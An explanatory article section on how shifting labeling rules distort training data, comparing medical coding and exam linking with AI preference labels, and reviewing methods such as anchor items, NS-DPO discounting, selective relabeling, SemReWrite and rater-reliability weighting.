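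Finally, anchors go out of date. The comparability ratio for Alzheimer's disease was 1.55 for deaths in 1996, but doctors then wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia" more often. ICD-9 classified such deaths as presenile dementia, and the count in that category rose from 11,877 in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio was at least 1.69 by 1998 and could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 by 1999, the year statisticians needed it for. Similarly, anchors written by an old chatbot may not show how raters judge a new one's longer or more skillful replies.

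### Linking through shared questions

Exam boards can't reuse a whole exam every year because students would learn the answers, so they put some of the same questions in two versions. The shared questions let them compare scores across versions and help them tell whether students have improved or the exam has become easier.

Suppose two exams have 50 questions each, 20 of them shared. One group averages 30 on the first exam, and another averages 33 on the second. If both groups average 12 out of 20 on the shared questions, they are probably about equally able, and the second exam is about 3 points easier. But if the first group averages 12 on the shared questions and the second averages 14, the second group seems stronger. A lead of 2 points out of 20 corresponds to 5 out of 50, so we would expect the second group to average 35 on the first exam. It averaged only 33 on the second, which suggests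 that the second exam is about 2 points harder.

Shared anchors let a developer make the same kind of adjustment for raters. Suppose raters marked 30% of a chatbot's ordinary replies as harmful last year and 24% this year, but marked 35% of the same 400 anchors as harmful last year and 41% this year. If the anchors resemble ordinary replies and the 6-point shift applies to both, raters using last year's standard would have marked only about 18% of this year's replies as harmful. The chatbot has then improved by about 12 points, twice the 6-point drop in the ordinary labels.

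The developer can also replace anchors gradually, so that no item has to remain useful forever. One set of items links the first year to the second, and a partly new set links the second to the third. But each link adds uncertainty. Two independent links with margins of 3.2 points each have a combined margin of about 4.5 points, and four have a combined margin of 6.4 points.

A shared question can also become easier if it leaks or if schools start to teach the topic. Exam boards look for questions whose results have changed much more than those of the others and may drop them from the comparison. An AI developer would need to do the same with an anchor question about who a country's current prime minister is, because once the prime minister changes, raters should mark the old reply as false even though their standard for truthfulness hasn't changed.

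## Training on labels gathered under different rules

Relabeling a few hundred anchor examples can show a developer that the labeling rule has changed, but the rest of the dataset still has the old labels. The developer can discard those labels, translate them, relabel the examples, merge categories until the two rules agree, give older labels less weight, or tell the model which rule produced each label. Someone usually has to decide first which rule the model should follow.

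### Discarding and relabeling

To discard old labels, a developer needs only the date of the change and enough newer labels. The model then loses whatever it could still have learned from the old ones, which matters most for rare conditions. Discarding them can still be worthwhile. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) found that training on a whole dataset worked much less well as conflicts between its preferences increased, while training on a selected part remained effective. Those conflicts came from combining judgments of different qualities, not from a change over time.

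A developer who knows which cases the new rule affects can discard only those. For heart attacks, that means dropping the older charts from weeks five to eight. The developer has to choose which charts to drop by the type of case, not by the label. In the earlier example of 1,000 borderline charts, coders labeled 20% of the 700 old charts positive and 60% of the 300 new ones. Because the new rule is broader, a developer might keep the 140 old positives and drop the 560 old negatives. The remaining charts would then be 73% positive, although coders using the new rule label only 60% of such charts positive.

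Relabeling keeps the old cases and gives them current labels. It requires the original records and someone to apply the new rule, so the cost grows with the number of cases. It fails when the records lack information the new rule requires. For example, if a diagnosis now requires a second sign of illness that nobody used to check for, no coder can apply the new rule to the old charts. An AI grader can relabel chatbot replies cheaply, but it may give the same verdicts as before even after its instructions change.

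### Translating and merging

A developer who has labeled a sample under both rules can use it to convert the remaining old labels. In the earlier anchor test, the new guideline also marked as harmful 130 of the 140 replies marked harmful under the old one, along with 34 of the other 260. The developer could therefore replace each old "harmful" label with a 93% probability that the reply is harmful under the new guideline, and each old "not harmful" label with a 13% probability.

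This gives about the right total if the anchors resemble the rest of the data, but it can be badly wrong for individual replies. If all 34 changes involved medical advice, for example, a reply to "Hello" would still get a 13% probability of harm. A better translation would use both the reply's content and its old label, which requires a larger sample labeled under both rules. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a related approach for groups of users who want different things. A developer trains a reward model for each group, takes a weighted average of their scores, and uses it to relabel the comparisons.

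Merging categories removes the distinction that the rules draw differently. It worked for the kidney-function outcomes because nobody needed to predict which formula a laboratory would use. Merging the codes for acute heart attacks, aftercare and old heart attacks would also give a six-week-old heart attack the same label in every year, but a model trained on the merged labels couldn't distinguish an emergency from a heart attack that happened ten years ago. Merging is useless when a new guideline reverses a preference, because if raters used to choose answer A and now choose answer B, the only label that fits both rules is "no preference".

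### Less weight for older labels

A developer can also keep every label but let the older ones count for less. Son and colleagues did this with Non-Stationary Direct Preference Optimization (NS-DPO). It modifies DPO, a common method that trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO gives each reply an implied score:

r = τ · ln(π(reply) / π_ref(reply))

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the reply, and π_ref is the probability that the original model gives it. A reply's score therefore rises as training makes the reply more likely. The penalty weight τ was called λ in the earlier formulas. The full score also has a term that is the same for all replies to a request, so it cancels out when we compare two replies.

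NS-DPO adjusts the model to make this sum over all the labels as small as possible:

loss = Σ −γ^(T − t − 1) · ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The function σ turns a score gap into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. T is the current time step, and t is the step when the rater gave the label. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The newest labels, from step T − 1, have a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by γ. With γ = 0.95, a label 14 steps older than the newest ones counts about half as much, and one 50 steps older about 8% as much. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

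The table shows the effect on a dataset of 100 steps with equally many labels in each.

| New rule starts at step | Share of labels under the new rule | Share of the total weight, with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

In the last row, ordinary training would mostly teach the model the old preference, while discounted training would mostly teach it the new one.

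### Tests on Llama 2

Son and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. They assigned 10,000 comparisons at random to 100 time steps. One public reward model supplied the labels before a chosen step, and another supplied them afterward. They also varied how often the two reward models disagreed, from 50% to 100% of comparisons. They then measured how often the trained language model scored the currently preferred reply higher.

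NS-DPO outperformed ordinary training by up to about 20 percentage points when most preferences had reversed and the change was recent. The two methods did about equally well when no more than 70% had reversed. They also did equally well when nothing had changed, so discounting did no harm in that test.

In another experiment, the labels at first favored helpful replies and later favored safe ones. NS-DPO was more than 10 points better when this change was gradual. For sudden changes in this dataset, the researchers set the discount factor using the date of the change, which they knew:

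γ = 1 − ln(100) / (100 − step of the change)

This gives labels from around the change at most about a hundredth of the weight of the newest labels. A developer who knew the date of the change that precisely could simply discard all labels from before it.

Discounting older labels is more useful when the date of the change is uncertain. In a smaller test with artificial data, preferences had been stable for about the last third of the period. Training on only the last 33 steps eventually worked about as well as NS-DPO, but a longer window included conflicting labels and reduced accuracy. NS-DPO stayed above 80% accuracy with any discount factor from 0.5 to 0.97.

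The researchers also proved a limit on how far their method can fall short of the best possible model, in a simplified setting. The limit shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. Comparable results without drift shrink as n^(−1/2), which takes only four times as many. The proof uses the discount factor

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

where B is the most that preferences could have drifted in total and d is the number of parameters in the simplified model. More drift calls for a smaller γ, but a developer would have to know B in advance.

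### When newer labels are worse

All the drift in these experiments was simulated. In practice, a new guideline may reverse only a few kinds of comparison and leave most old labels valid, but NS-DPO discounts every old label. *PEARL* (2026) studies a related problem, in which only some users' preferences change, and argues that preferences usually settle after a transition. NS-DPO keeps discounting even then, so with γ = 0.95 the total weight of the labels never exceeds that of 20 steps of new labels, even if the rule has been the same for 200 steps.

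Giving older labels less weight is the wrong correction if the older rule was better. Son and colleagues assume that present preferences matter most. If their labels had changed from favoring safety to favoring helpfulness, the same method would presumably have taught the model to put helpfulness ahead of safety. Discounting older labels would also strengthen the worse standard if a hospital's newer codes reflect a payment rule that rewards doubtful diagnoses, or if a chatbot's newer labels come from users who like flattery.

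Relying on old labels is risky too. Keswani and colleagues cite simulations in which a fixed reward model led to misaligned behavior as people's preferences changed. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, asks whether safety constraints should take precedence over newer preferences. A developer could exempt safety labels from the discount, for example, but would again have to judge which rule is better.

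### Telling the model which rule applies

If the rule version S_t is one of the model's inputs, the model can learn P(Y|X,S_t) for each version instead of an average across versions. Users then set that input to the current rule version. The old labels keep their full weight, and the model can still learn from them whatever the rules have in common.

Son and colleagues tried something similar by adding the time step to each prompt. They used survey questions about global issues, with labels that gradually changed from American opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO reached more than 60% accuracy and ordinary training about 55%. Adding the time step made no meaningful difference.

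This is weaker evidence against tagging labels with a rule version than it may seem. The model had to work out from 100 separate time steps when opinions had changed, and it was tested on step 101, which had not appeared in training. Son and colleagues did not test a tag such as "guideline 3", which would appear on many training labels and again when people used the model.

This approach needs the correct rule version for every label and enough labels under the new rule. It can fail when the rule version is strongly correlated with another feature of the data. For example, if the old labels all cover short replies from an older chatbot and the new labels cover no short replies, the model can't learn how today's raters would judge short replies.

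### Relabeling only the affected records

Two methods from August 2026 try to change only what a new rule affects. Lamaakal's method is for rules that a computer can apply. Suppose the bank that lowers its threshold from 5,000 to 3,000 flags only foreign transactions. A domestic transaction then fails the "foreign" condition under both versions of the rule, so its label can't change, whatever the amount.

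The program logs which conditions determined each label. When the rule changes, it compares the two versions and sets aside every record whose label provably stays the same. It applies the new rule to the remaining records and sends people the cases that require judgment. Finally, it trains the existing model on the records whose labels changed and a sample of unchanged ones, so that the model keeps what is still correct.

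Lamaakal tested the method on four collections of financial, census, network and research-paper data, with 169,343 to 6.4 million records each.

| Method | Accuracy | Affected records found | Records processed again | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 82.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 s |
| Train on the newest 20% | 88.5% | 63.2% | 20% | 389 s |
| Update affected records only | 92.3% | 94.6% | 14.7% | 179 s |
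| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 100% | 993 s |

The selective update was almost as accurate as relabeling everything and took less than a fifth of the time. But some figures are hard to reconcile. A random 14.7% of the records should include about 14.7% of the affected ones, yet the paper reports that random selection found 71.1%, so it is unclear what that column measures. The times reported for the individual datasets average about 120 and 894 seconds, not 179 and 993, though they also show that the selective update was much faster. The method should find every affected record under the conditions of Lamaakal's proof, so the tests apparently did not meet those conditions.

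Lamaakal also made up the rule changes, for example by moving a threshold from the 75th percentile to the 60th. The method seems to suit categories of diagnosis codes, which are explicit lists. It would help less with a guideline such as "prefer the more helpful reply", because people would have to judge most of the cases. It also depends on a record of which conditions determined each label. Without that record, the program had to reprocess everything, which took 862 seconds.

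### Rewriting part of a vision model

The other method, SemReWrite, updates an image classifier when its categories change, such as when "vehicle" splits into "car" and "truck". Since unlabeled images can't reveal a new labelling rule, Lamaakal and colleagues give the program the old and new definitions and a few newly labeled images. The program estimates how likely the change is to affect each image x, as a number a(x) between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the model's numerical representation of the image, h(x), in proportion:

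new h(x) = h(x) + a(x) · M · h(x)

M is a small set of learned adjustments. The program also rescales the result to a standard length. When a(x) is near 0, the representation hardly changes. Training rewards the program for learning the new labels, preserving old answers that are still valid, and suppressing outdated ones.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such an update. Suppose a revision affects 5% of images. A model that gets 95% of the other images right and every affected one wrong still has an accuracy of about 90%. Lamaakal and colleagues therefore report separate measures:

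- **Rewrite accuracy (RA)** is the share of affected images that the model labels correctly under the new rule.
- **Preservation accuracy (PA)** is the share of unaffected images that it labels correctly.
- **Obsolete retention** measures how much the model still favors outdated answers, so lower is better.

The selective revision score combines the two accuracy measures as 2 · RA · PA / (RA + PA), which is low if either one is low. The table shows results with four newly labeled images for each changed category.

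| Method | Rewrite accuracy | Preservation accuracy | Obsolete retention | Selective revision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 51.6 | 94.2 | 41.8 | 66.7 |
| New definitions, no training | 65.8 | 92.5 | 29.7 | 76.9 |
| Retrain the whole model on the new labels | 84.7 | 80.1 | 13.6 | 82.3 |
| Mix stored older examples into training | 78.4 | 91.0 | 21.9 | 84.2 |
| SemReWrite | 88.9 | 93.4 | 7.9 | 91.1 |

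Giving the model the new definitions without any training helped, but it still got about a third of the affected images wrong. Retraining the whole model taught it the new rule but made it less accurate on images whose labels had not changed. As the number of new labels per changed category rose from one to 16, accuracy on the affected images (rewrite accuracy) increased from 74.2% to 90.1%, while accuracy on the unchanged ones (preservation accuracy) fell from 84.8% to 74.2%. A developer who tested only the affected images would have seen steady improvement and missed the decline.

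Using older examples, by contrast, preserved outdated answers along with valid ones. When the researchers removed the part of SemReWrite's training that suppresses outdated answers, preservation accuracy hardly changed, but obsolete retention rose from 7.9 to 18.9.

In a longer test, the paper reports 88.7% overall accuracy after one revision, with 89.2% on affected images and 93.5% on unaffected ones. Overall accuracy can't be lower than the accuracy on both groups, so either the figures come from different test images or at least one is wrong.

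SemReWrite works less well when the new definition is vague. Removing important details from the definitions reduced rewrite accuracy to 77.6%. It also can't learn distinctions the image doesn't show, such as whether a car has a commercial registration. Neither paper tested medical codes or preference labels, but the separate measures would be useful for both. For example, after refusal guidelines change, a developer could test a chatbot separately on requests the change affects and on those it doesn't.

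### Raters who adopt a new rule early

Some training methods estimate how reliable each rater is and give more weight to the better ones. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each comparison has one true preference, which their program infers from several raters' votes. The program then estimates how often each rater is right, uses those estimates to infer the true preferences again, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Comparisons on which reliable raters agree get more weight in training, and the program drops comparisons it classifies as ties.

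The method generally helps when raters disagree because some of them are careless. On one dataset, adding it to DPO raised a Llama 3 model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%. Results also improved in most of the other comparisons, though they got slightly worse in a few.

But the method could make matters worse during a rule change. Suppose two of ten raters adopt a new guideline early, and it reverses the answer to 20 of every 100 comparisons. The other eight usually outvote them on those comparisons, so the program estimates that the two are wrong about 20% of the time. If only the two early adopters and two of the others rate one of those comparisons, a simple count would be a tie, and the developer would leave the comparison out. The program instead gives more weight to the two raters who still follow the old guideline and records the outdated answer.

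Huang and colleagues did not test a change of guidelines, so this objection is an argument rather than a reported result. One of their findings does make it more plausible, because the raters with the lowest reliability scores had mostly labeled very few comparisons, which made their scores unstable. New hires would also have labeled few comparisons, and they may have learned only the new guideline.

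If all the raters switched to new rules on the same day, they would keep agreeing with one another and all look reliable. The program would give full weight to both the old and new labels, even where they contradict each other.

A developer can reduce the problem by estimating rater reliability separately for each guideline version. The developer can also check where the supposedly unreliable raters disagree with the others. Careless raters should make mistakes across many kinds of comparison, while raters who adopted the new guideline early should differ mainly on the cases it affects.

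### What to record with each label

Most of these repairs depend on information that someone must save when the label is made. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to deal with changes in raters' labels over time. These checks can reveal a shift, but without further records a developer may not know which labels to repair.

| Record | What it allows a developer to do |
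|---|---|
| Date | Discard or discount labels from before a change |
| Rater | Distinguish a change of staff from a change of rule, and compare the same person's labels over time |
| Guideline version, including later clarifications | Find the labels that a revision affects, or give the model the version as an input |
| Grader version and full prompt | Find and redo the labels from one version of an AI grader |

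The developer also needs the requests and replies, the text of each guideline, and preferably access to the old graders. A guideline's version number is of little use without the text. Keeping some rules outside the labels, as OpenAI did with its editable written rules, means that a revision affects fewer labels.

Public datasets often lack these details. HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets Huang and colleagues used, does not identify its raters. The researchers used each label's position in the list as a substitute, so "rater 3" may be several people. They still found consistent differences between positions, but acknowledge that the substitution makes their reliability estimates less precise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that when groups of raters want different things, anonymous labels are not enough to learn the best compromise between them. Even minimal information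 about the raters helps. A code name for each rater would often be enough and would not reveal who the person is.

Hospitals that hide exact dates to protect patients' privacy could still release the coding edition and disease definition used for each record. For sepsis, they would first have to find out which definition each doctor was following.
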